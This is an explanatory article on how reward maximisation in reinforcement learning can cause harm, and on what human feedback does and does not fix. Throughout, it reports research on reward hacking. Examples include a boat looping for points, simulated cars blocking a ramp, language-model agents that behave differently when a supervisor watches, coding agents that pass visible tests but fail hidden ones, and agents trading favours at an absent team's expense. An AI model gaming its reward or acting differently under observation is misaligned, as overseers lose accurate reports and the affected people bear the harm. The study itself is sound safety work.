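# Harm from reward maximisation in reinforcement learning, and what human feedback changes

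## What is claimed about reward, harm and human feedback?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour maximises a numerical reward. In the simplest case, a designer writes the formula that calculates the reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to master Go and Atari games, control robots and automate share trading, and it is now a routine stage in training language models.

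The formula can reward something other than what its designer intended. Since at least 2016, researchers have warned that this mismatch could injure people or cost them money, and they have proposed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as one remedy. In RLHF, people say which of two behaviours or answers is better, and a neural network called the reward model learns from these comparisons to predict their choices. The system is then trained to increase the reward model's score instead of one from a hand-written formula. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude made the method famous.

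### Reward and return

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a cleaning robot that earns 1 point for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. In reinforcement learning terms, the robot is the *agent*. Its *actions* are what it can do at a given moment, such as driving forward or switching on the brush. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action based on its sensor readings, and training changes this rule. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the points, and the *return* is the total for a whole run. If the robot cleans the attic and the kitchen, its return is 1 + 3 = 4.

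Suppose the battery lasts for two rooms. The robot can then earn 3, 4 or 5 points depending on which two it cleans, and the best policy is to clean the bedroom and the kitchen. Now suppose the owners lock the kitchen on half of all days, and the robot finds this out only after using the charge to get there. Choosing the bedroom and kitchen then earns 5 points on half the days and 2 on the others, an average of 3.5, while the bedroom and attic always earn 3. The best policy is still to choose the bedroom and kitchen, because reinforcement learning maximises the average, or *expected*, return.

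OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the subject, puts this in symbols. Let $\pi$ be a policy, $\tau$ one run (the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish) and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. Then

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t, \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right], \qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi).$$

$R(\tau)$ is the return of the run, $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of an agent that follows $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, which maximises $J$. If a run has no natural end, designers usually multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This keeps the sum finite and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

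In practice, training rarely finds $\pi^*$. It changes the policy in small steps towards a higher $J$. Either way, $J$ counts only the points, so a robot that gouges the floorboards on its way to the kitchen gets the same return as one that leaves them alone.

### The boat race

A well-known example of a reward that did not match its intended goal comes from the video game CoastRunners. Players race boats around a course, and most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that a high score would reflect a good race.

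In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent circled an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Although it never finished the race, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way.

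The agent had learned successfully. Circling earned a higher score than racing, and the score was the only measure the agent had, so a better algorithm would have had no reason to return to the course. The problem was the difference between the *true objective*, which is what the designers wanted (to win the race), and the *proxy reward*, which stood in for it but matched it only in part (the score).

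DeepMind (2020) later presented the story as a lesson about shaping rewards, which are small rewards given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they have a particular mathematical form, in which, roughly, they add up to zero over any trip that ends where it began. The boat shows why this form matters, because it collected points on every lap. In OpenAI's own account, however, the points were already part of the game, and the team used them unchanged rather than adding rewards to help the agent learn.

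Clark and Amodei called the episode harmless and amusing. They also warned that designers often fall back on proxies that are easy to measure, and that this sometimes leads to "undesired or even dangerous actions", though they gave no example of a dangerous one. They listed human feedback among the remedies and thought a very small amount of it might have stopped the circling, but they reported no trial. They also cautioned that a neural network that works out a reward for a new setting could assign high values to behaviour that serves no real goal.

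### Where the claim comes from

In the essay *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Liu (2023) wrote that ordinary reinforcement learning learns the highest-reward path to a stated objective, "sometimes involving actions that lead to economic or physical harm". Liu wrote that RLHF gives "more nuanced guidance", and that there is "strong evidence" that it trains models to respect both explicit intentions (following instructions) and implicit ones (staying truthful, unbiased and unhurtful). Liu was then a final-year undergraduate, and the essay was one of two runners-up in MIT's *Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize*, which drew nearly 60 entries. The essay reviews other people's work and reports no experiments, so the strength of its claims depends on its sources.

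There are three claims in the passage, and they need different evidence:

- Maximising reward causes physical or economic harm, at least sometimes.
- Human feedback guides a system in a more nuanced way than a written reward does.
- Experiments show that systems trained on human feedback do what people intend, including what nobody spelled out.

For the claim about harm, Liu cites a survey, *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021). The survey retells the boat race, calls it "perhaps more amusing than concerning", and adds that such mistakes could be much more of a problem in real-world settings, where "unintended actions could lead to economic or physical harm". Liu writes "sometimes" where the survey has "could", which presents a possible harm as one that already occurs. Liu's sentence also covers reinforcement learning in general,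 while the survey was discussing misspecified rewards.

The survey had few incidents to draw on because, as Whittlestone and colleagues wrote, reinforcement learning was not yet widely deployed. It listed only a few practical uses, which were Facebook notifications, the cooling of Google's data centres, parts of J.P. Morgan's electronic trading, and some robotics and manufacturing.

Their example of economic harm is a thought experiment from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). Someone asks a question-answering system for the price of a stock one week ahead. If a respected system forecasts that the company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and pull out, and the company may fail as a result. The forecast would then count as correct. The proposed remedy is for the operators to choose at random whether to read an answer or score it, so that the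 system earns reward only for forecasts that nobody acted on. This remedy does not involve human feedback.

One well-documented accident or loss would be enough to make Liu's "sometimes" true, provided it resulted from behaviour that the reward made worthwhile. A crash caused by a broken sensor would not count. Neither would a car hitting a pedestrian early in training, because the car would not yet have learned to maximise its reward. Whittlestone and colleagues treat harm during exploration separately, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it.

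### Harm the designer did not want, and harm to others

Whittlestone and colleagues also distinguish two ways a reward function can cause harm. First, it may fail to capture what the designer wanted, as in the boat race. Many real tasks have no easily defined objective, and it is hard to predict what an agent will do with the definition it is given. Second, the reward may capture exactly what the designer wanted, but the resulting behaviour harms someone else.

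Their example of harm to others is the software that chooses what people see on social media to make a click as likely as possible. They report the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that these algorithms have changed users to make their clicks easier to predict, rather than finding what they like, and have moved them towards more extreme content in the process. Russell suggests that this contributed substantially to a resurgence of fascism, which is a very large conjecture. The mechanism is easier to accept because it requires no mistake by the designer. Engagement rises both when people find things they enjoy and when they see something divisive, and the company may earn the same income either way.

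*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses side effects, the changes an agent makes to parts of the world that its reward ignores. It treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding externalities, the economists' term for harms that fall on outsiders. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to prevent it.

Some cases can be classed either as a reward that missed its designer's purpose or as one that met it but harmed other people. Whittlestone and colleagues put the bankruptcy forecast in the first group. But the person in the original example wanted to make money by trading the stock, and a trader who had bet against the company would be pleased with the result. The loss would fall on the shareholders and employees, whom nobody consulted.

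A designer who dislikes an agent's behaviour has a motive to correct it, and a few people watching the boat would probably have objected to the circling. When the behaviour suits the designer but hurts a third party, human feedback helps only if the people who give it know and care about the harm, and the designer usually chooses those people.

### "More nuanced guidance" and "strong evidence"

The idea that human feedback is more nuanced is appealing because people can often recognise a good race or a tactful answer even if they could not write a formula for one. Someone who watches a whole run can also take the fires and collisions into account without having listed them beforehand.

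A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, whereas a formula can assign an exact number to every step. Liu concedes in the same essay that feedback often comes only as preference orderings, which convey limited information, and that annotators disagree. So if the claim is right, it is because people's choices reflect things the formula leaves out, and how much they reflect depends on what people notice.

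Reinforcement learning and RLHF also differ less than Liu's essay suggests. Both train an agent to maximise reward, and they differ in where the reward comes from. The essay describes human feedback as something the agent receives in addition to its reward, but in the system Liu offers as evidence, the feedback supplies the reward.

That system is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further with RLHF and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. The pairing of explicit and implicit intentions comes from the paper's introduction, where it describes the researchers' aim. Their results were more mixed, with small gains on toxicity and no significant gain on bias, so the paper does not support the word "unbiased" in Liu's list. Liu's longer version from March 2023, *Perspectives on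 the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, changes "strong evidence" to "evidence", perhaps because Liu had second thoughts about the strength of the case.

Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the researchers and the about 40 contractors they hired to label data, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The procedure takes third parties into account only as far as that group did.

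Another problem with using InstructGPT to show that human feedback prevents the harms of reward maximisation is that the paper's main comparison is with GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text on web pages, not to maximise a hand-written reward, as the boat was trained to do. InstructGPT may well be an improvement on GPT-3 without showing that human feedback prevents those harms. A direct test would train the same agent twice, once on a hand-written reward and once on human feedback, and compare the damage.

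## Why can the highest-scoring behaviour be harmful?

A reward that ignores the floorboards gives the cleaning robot no reason to damage them unless the damage helps it earn more reward. Suppose the battery lasts for two rooms if the robot keeps to the carpet, and the best return it can get that way is 5 points. Cutting across the bare boards scratches them but saves enough charge to clean the third room, which raises the return to 6 points. The best policy therefore scratches the floor on every run.

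The owners would weigh the extra point against the cost of repairing the floor. The reward function has no term for the floor, so training favours the short cut whether the repair costs £10 or £10,000. The same is true of anything else that the reward function omits and the agent can use up to get more reward, such as other people's time.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter, so it hides things in the wrong cupboards. Their collection of 26 first-hand accounts also includes AlphaGo's "Move 37", which broke a convention of Go and helped the program win its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The search that finds a harmful short cut can also find a good move that no person had considered, so training an agent less hard also makes it less likely to find such moves.

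### The blocked ramp

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting on a ramp to join twenty cars on a highway. The city wants to reduce the average journey time, but speed is easier to measure, so the city rewards the car's software for the average speed of all 21 cars. The other cars have to slow down a little if the self-driving car merges, but can move freely if it stays on the ramp. The journey is 1,500 metres long, and timing stops at 300 seconds for any car that has not arrived.

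| | The car merges | The car blocks the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 26 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 26 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Mean speed | 26 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Mean journey time | 57.7 s | 61.9 s |

Blocking the ramp earns the higher reward but makes the average journey longer. The reward rises because a stationary car can lower the sum of the speeds by only 26 m/s, while the other twenty cars gain 4 m/s each. But the stationary car's journey time keeps growing for as long as it waits. The highway drivers save about 154 seconds in total, so blocking increases the mean journey time once the ramp car's journey takes longer than about 212 seconds.

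Rewarding a low mean journey time can also favour blocking the ramp. With 100 cars on the highway and the same speeds, blocking it would reduce the mean time to 52.5 seconds. A city that really wanted the lowest mean time would then leave the driver on the ramp on purpose, and the harm would be an externality instead of a mistake in the reward.

The example simplifies a simulation from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, who sort faulty rewards by what is wrong with them:

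- Wrong weights ("misweighting"): the reward counts the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A traffic reward might include both journey time and acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, but give acceleration too little weight. Leaving a cost out altogether is like giving it a weight of zero.
- Wrong concept ("ontological" misspecification): the reward measures the goal by something else, as when average speed replaces average journey time.
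- Wrong scope: the reward measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. If a city monitors only its highways, the software can push the congestion onto local streets.

Competent designers make these mistakes because a reward can look sensible at each step while the total favours harmful behaviour. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) write that designers misjudge how much small rewards will amount to over a long run and mispredict which actions will earn the most. According to the paper, most known cases involve rewards that are too generous to some behaviour. The researchers also repaired some of Pan's proxies with preference comparisons.

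### Nine faulty rewards in simulation

Pan's group tested the idea in four simulators. The first modelled traffic in which most cars followed a standard model of human driving. The second modelled a COVID outbreak using data from Austin, Texas, and the agent tightened or loosened social distancing rules. The third was the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. The fourth modelled patients with type 1 diabetes, and the agent decided every five minutes how much insulin to give.

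The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents' behaviour with a separate true reward. They repeated the training with neural networks of different sizes to see what happens as agents get better at earning the proxy reward.

| Simulator | Fault | Proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
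| Traffic | Weights | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weights | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Concept | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weights | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Concept | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
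| Diabetes | Concept | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, it dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. On the highway, small networks learned to merge and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the ramp. Someone who had tested only the small networks would have had little warning of this change.

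A fall in the true reward isn't always what most people would call harm. With the COVID proxy, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill. In the diabetes simulator, the larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. That is a serious problem for a patient who cannot afford the insulin, but many doctors would call the proxy the better objective. The traffic results are the clearest cases of damage, though all nine results came from simulations.

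Pan's group also wrote the faulty rewards deliberately, so five out of nine says little about how often real rewards go wrong.

### Do the results hold up?

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later trained agents in three of the simulators and compared each agent with a *reference policy*, an ordinary way of doing the task, such as driving the way people usually do. The scores below are all negative, so closer to zero is better.

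| True reward | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The last column rules out a weak learning algorithm as the explanation. The agents could learn to do better than the reference policy when the reward was correct, but did far worse when it was wrong.

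Laidlaw and colleagues swapped Pan's rewards, so their diabetes result is not a replication of Pan's. Their true reward was the patient's health, and their proxy favoured saving money on insulin. The agent trained on the proxy let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range, which is a much plainer example of harm than an expensive treatment.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the reward weights in its COVID benchmark. The proxy gives infections a weight of 10, restrictions 0.1 and abrupt changes 0.01. The true reward adds political cost, also with a weight of 10. The proxy therefore omits a term that matters as much as infections, so it's not very surprising that ignoring it does damage.

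*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the true objective. Pan's group expected it to become more pronounced as models grew, but two 2026 papers cast doubt on this. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking in coding agents by comparing their scores on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models tended to have a smaller gap, though none closed it completely. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern, though its 32-billion-parameter model still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9 per cent when trained with an improved reward.

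One explanation, which *SpecBench* supports, is that stronger language models are better at inferring what the tests are for. Pan's networks had not been trained on any text about roads or commuters, so a larger network was only better at earning reward.

A model that knows more can still learn harmful behaviour that scores well. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the quick route crossed a tile that deducted points from the visible score only when a supervisor was present. A hidden score deducted them every time. After training, the largest model earned about 40 visible points but only 25 hidden ones. The models had shown no such gap before training.

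The models were also trained on a miniature version of the boat race. They stepped back and forth over a single arrow and earned about 22 points, when completing laps would have earned roughly 50. The models had settled on the first behaviour they found that earned points, so the harmful behaviour was not the highest-scoring one. A better search would have fixed this case, but it caused the problem on the highway.

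### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people start trying to score well on it. Exam results usually reflect what students know, but a student with enough at stake can raise their result by cheating.

In reinforcement learning, Goodhart's law predicts that training on a proxy will first improve performance on the true objective and later worsen it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated many small artificial worlds, drew a true reward and a series of proxies at random for each, and gradually increased the pressure to maximise the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Random rewards are not much like the ones designers write, so the percentage won't carry over to real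 systems, but it shows that the pattern can occur without unusual conditions.

The explanation is geometric if we treat each policy as a point in space, with coordinates that give how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the point as far as possible in that direction. If the proxy reward used in training and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, training almost always improves both at first. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it. The movement that most increases the proxy reward can then reduce the true reward.

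In the highway example, the software first raises the average speed by driving well. Once it can't improve its driving any further, it can raise the average only by keeping a car off the road. As Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, higher speeds go with shorter journeys among ordinary drivers, who hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, but an optimiser moves to the kind of behaviour that the designer never saw.

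A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward therefore gives little assurance against reward hacking. Pan's group measured the correlation across runs and found reward hacking even where it was clearly positive.

### How bad can it get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions there is no limit to the loss. Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about. More of each is better, but raising any one uses up a shared resource. The robot's proxy counts only $J < L$ of these attributes.

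Their example is a website that recommends content. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is their sum. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The company rewards its software for revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the site starts with 1 unit of revenue, 3 of quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The software could first move to 5 units of each, which raises the total to 20 and the proxy, the sum of revenue and quality, from 4 to 10. But the proxy can still rise to its maximum of 14.1, where revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then also 14.1, less than at the start.

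The software ends up there because, as long as some diversity is left, it can give up a little, use the attention this frees to raise revenue, and score higher. So if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute must have reached its minimum, which is their first theorem. They note that this doesn't by itself make the result bad, since the minimum may be quite tolerable.

The second theorem covers worlds where the minimum is not tolerable. It assumes that, for any $u$, the possible states with a total value of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. For any $u$, however low, and any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, maximising the proxy will eventually push the total value down to $u$ or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

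The proof uses the same exchange. Among the states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. The robot can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute a little further and raising a counted one. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least $u$, so it must be worth less than $u$.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumptions that every attribute competes with every other, the proxy never changes, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can. Reducing the unrewarded attributes must also keep freeing resources. In the website example the loss stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would free no more attention. A real company would presumably also notice that its users were leaving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting a person revise the proxy at regular intervals can avoid the loss, at least in theory. The theorem is best read as a warning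 about leaving a powerful optimiser unsupervised with a fixed, incomplete reward.

### Can a simpler reward ever be safe?

A designer might hope to leave out only the details that don't matter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an exact test. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

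$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, the proxy ranks two policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way.

Suppose the owners of the cleaning robot value all three rooms equally, at 1 point each, but reward it only for the attic and the bedroom. This simplification is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no set of clean rooms earns more reward than another set that the owners value more. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because the robot then earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owners would prefer.

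Even the safe version fails if the robot can leave things to chance. Compare a robot that cleans the attic on half of all days with one that cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but the owners' own values are 0.5 and 1. The paper proves that this is general. When policies can include any mixture of chances, the only proxies that can never reverse a ranking are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and those that give every policy the same score. (If the true reward itself is indifferent between all policies, any proxy will do.)

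This result is less damning than it sounds because the test is very strict. One reversed pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if no training process would ever reach those policies. According to the paper, hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw and colleagues use a more practical test. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, and they count training on it as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the highway example, the trained software is reward hacking only if it drives worse than ordinary drivers do. Otherwise, the reward may be imperfect, but using it has done no harm compared with ordinary driving.

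### Harm while the agent is still learning

A robot can cause harm while exploring even when its reward is correct. If it loses 100 points for each broken vase, it may still break several early on, though the damage should become rarer with training. Researchers call the attempt to prevent this early harm *safe exploration*. If the reward instead leaves out the vase and the shortest route runs through it, the robot learns to break the vase, and more training makes it do so more consistently.

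The remedies differ too. Letting the robot make its early mistakes in a simulator protects real vases from those mistakes, but it does not help if the learned policy breaks vases because that earns more reward. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a penalty on changes that are hard to reverse, which could help in both cases, because a broken vase is hard to restore whether the robot was experimenting or following its best policy.

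A correct reward can also leave an agent with a harmful policy if learning goes wrong. One of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles put the agent on an island, where it had to reach a goal without stepping into the water. It lost a point for each step, and the run ended when it reached the goal or entered the water. Smaller models often failed to find the goal, and training reinforced walking into the water because this ended the run sooner and lost fewer points than wandering. The best policy was to go to the goal, so their failure came from too little successful optimisation.

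### Why some faulty rewards do no damage

An incomplete reward does not always lead to disaster, and reinforcement learning would hardly be usable if it did. For four of Pan's nine proxies, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. In about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward did not rise and then fall.

One reason is that the reward may omit a harm, but the omission is dangerous only when the agent can earn more reward by causing more of that harm. In Riverraid, the agent had no such incentive. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying in the air and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, shot less and survived longer. Surviving longer also took the plane past more checkpoints, which earn points, so the agent did not have to give up score to fly longer.

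But the same proxy also shows why it's hard to declare a reward safe. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on, so the plane was in no danger and had no need to shoot. In a separate Riverraid test that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training went on. The table of nine results lists that kind of fault as harmless because it records what happened when the networks got larger. Whether a proxy counts as harmless can therefore depend on which kind of improvement the researchers tried.

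A faulty reward does not always cause harm, and a designer may use one for years without any. But that is weak evidence about what will happen with a different network or longer training.

### Can designers penalise side effects?

If the harm comes from effects the reward omits, one answer is to penalise the agent for them. A designer can add a term for damage to the floorboards, but not for effects nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its proxy would be a real gain, but they also say that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes.

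Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to write a penalty that needs no such list. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The function $d$ measures how far the resulting state $s_{t+1}$ is from a baseline $s'_{t+1}$, which represents the undisturbed world. $\beta$ sets how much disturbance matters compared with the task. It has to be high enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but low enough to let it break eggs when asked for an omelette.

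Choosing the baseline is difficult. With the obvious choice, the world as it was when the agent started, the agent loses points for every change, so it will try to prevent the ones other people make. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt, because the customer would change the world irreversibly by eating the sushi.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing fixes this but creates another problem. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt and break. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, so that the world ends up as if it had never intervened.

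Krakovna and colleagues chose to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, then project both versions forward to catch delayed damage. For $d$, they used *relative reachability*, which identifies the states of the world that the agent can reach less easily than it could have from the baseline, and averages the loss over all states. In their small grid worlds, this combination avoided both kinds of bad behaviour. It also distinguished large from small damage, whereas a simpler measure gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

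A penalty for making states permanently unreachable doesn't measure damage very well, though. Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, so there are eight possible states. If the agent can break vases but not mend them, breaking the first makes four of the eight states permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the third adds only 0.125. An agent that has already broken two vases therefore has little reason to spare the last one, although the owner may value it just as much as the others.

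The penalty would probably not cover the blocked ramp either. A stopped car can start again at any time, so a penalty on irreversible changes alone would be close to zero. The driver's lost time is irreversible, but it adds to the penalty only if the description of the world includes it.

Such a description is hard to obtain outside a grid world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing measures of impact require the state of the world to be observable, whereas advanced agents can work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe in full. A related method, attainable utility preservation, instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method and adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent runs,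 with a guarantee on how often the agent will violate a limit. This helps with choosing $\beta$, but someone still has to choose the scores that represent the other goals.

Penalties can work better when the designer knows whom to protect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that grant each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Penalising favours that hurt the absent team cut harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent in the cases designed to tempt the agents. It also cut the share of favours they granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the improvement came from helping less. More than half of the harm remained, even though the penalty directly targeted it.

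Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise the distance between the trained policy and the reference policy. Ordinary drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so doing this incurs a large penalty even if nobody has thought to forbid it. One version of the method compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. With its best settings, the true reward in traffic improved from the reference policy's −2.28 thousand to −1.15 thousand. In the COVID simulator it improved only from −12.26 to −11.17, whereas training on the true reward had reached −2.65. Staying close to the reference policy prevents many new kinds of harm, but it also rules out many improvements and does nothing about harm that the reference policy already causes.

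The researchers also picked those best settings using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who needs a proxy because the true reward is unknown cannot do that.

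## Has reward maximisation caused physical harm?

As of December 2026, there is no well-documented case of a vehicle, robot or medical system injuring someone because it was maximising a badly chosen reward. Weaker evidence is easier to find, and it helps to sort the evidence into three grades:

- Harm in the world: a person got hurt or something broke, and the behaviour responsible earned more reward than a safer alternative would have.
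- Harm in simulation or in records: an agent did something dangerous in a simulator, or gave advice that looks dangerous beside the records of past cases.
- Harm deduced from a reward function: the arithmetic gives a dangerous act a higher score than a safe one, whether or not any agent has learned to do it.

The traffic, epidemic and insulin experiments all took place in simulators. Research on self-driving cars has the clearest examples of harm deduced from a reward function.

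### How much driving is a crash worth?

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of the reward functions in detail. For nine of these, they could calculate the return for three trips: one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway, one where it stays parked, and one where it arrives safely. Almost anyone would rank the safe arrival first and the crash last, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

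CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, came with a five-part reward. The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress along the route and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, assuming, as Knox and colleagues do, that damage runs from 0 to 1. It also loses up to 2 points for moving onto the pavement and up to 2 for moving into the other lane, depending on how much of the car has crossed over.

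Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car crashes halfway, at 60 km/h and in the wrong lane. It earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. The total is about 501, while a parked car earns 0. The car earns one point per metre, so the penalty for destroying it equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The damage penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger for staying parked to score higher.

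| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

CIRL, which learned to drive in the same simulator, lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. But it also earned points for speed ten times a second, so at 60 km/h it gained 100 points in less than a fifth of a second.

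Arriving safely earns the most in every row, so a car that can arrive safely has no incentive to crash. A crash also ends the run, so the car loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the route. In CARLA, that loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. A car that crashes with 10 metres to go loses only about 12 points out of 1,003. The larger problem is that most of these rewards give a car that drives badly no incentive to stay off the road.

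The two functions that scored parking above crashing still tolerate a great many crashes. Knox and colleagues looked for the probability $p$ of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average:

$$G(\text{park})=p\,G(\text{arrive})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With LeTS-Drive, a safe trip scores about 89 points more than staying parked, and a crash scores about 2,222 points less. Twenty-five safe trips therefore make up for one crash, which puts $p$ at 0.96. Each trip is only 40 metres long, so the reward favours driving as long as the car covers at least 1.02 km per collision. (The paper prints a crash score of −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but the 1.02 km follows only from the full penalty.)

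For comparison, Knox's group estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for alcohol. The strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, would still favour driving with a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers. Police reports miss many minor collisions, and the LeTS-Drive car drove through a crowd at under 5 km/h, so it had far more chances to hit someone per kilometre than a car on a highway. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, where crashes hardly matter. However, these factors would have to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

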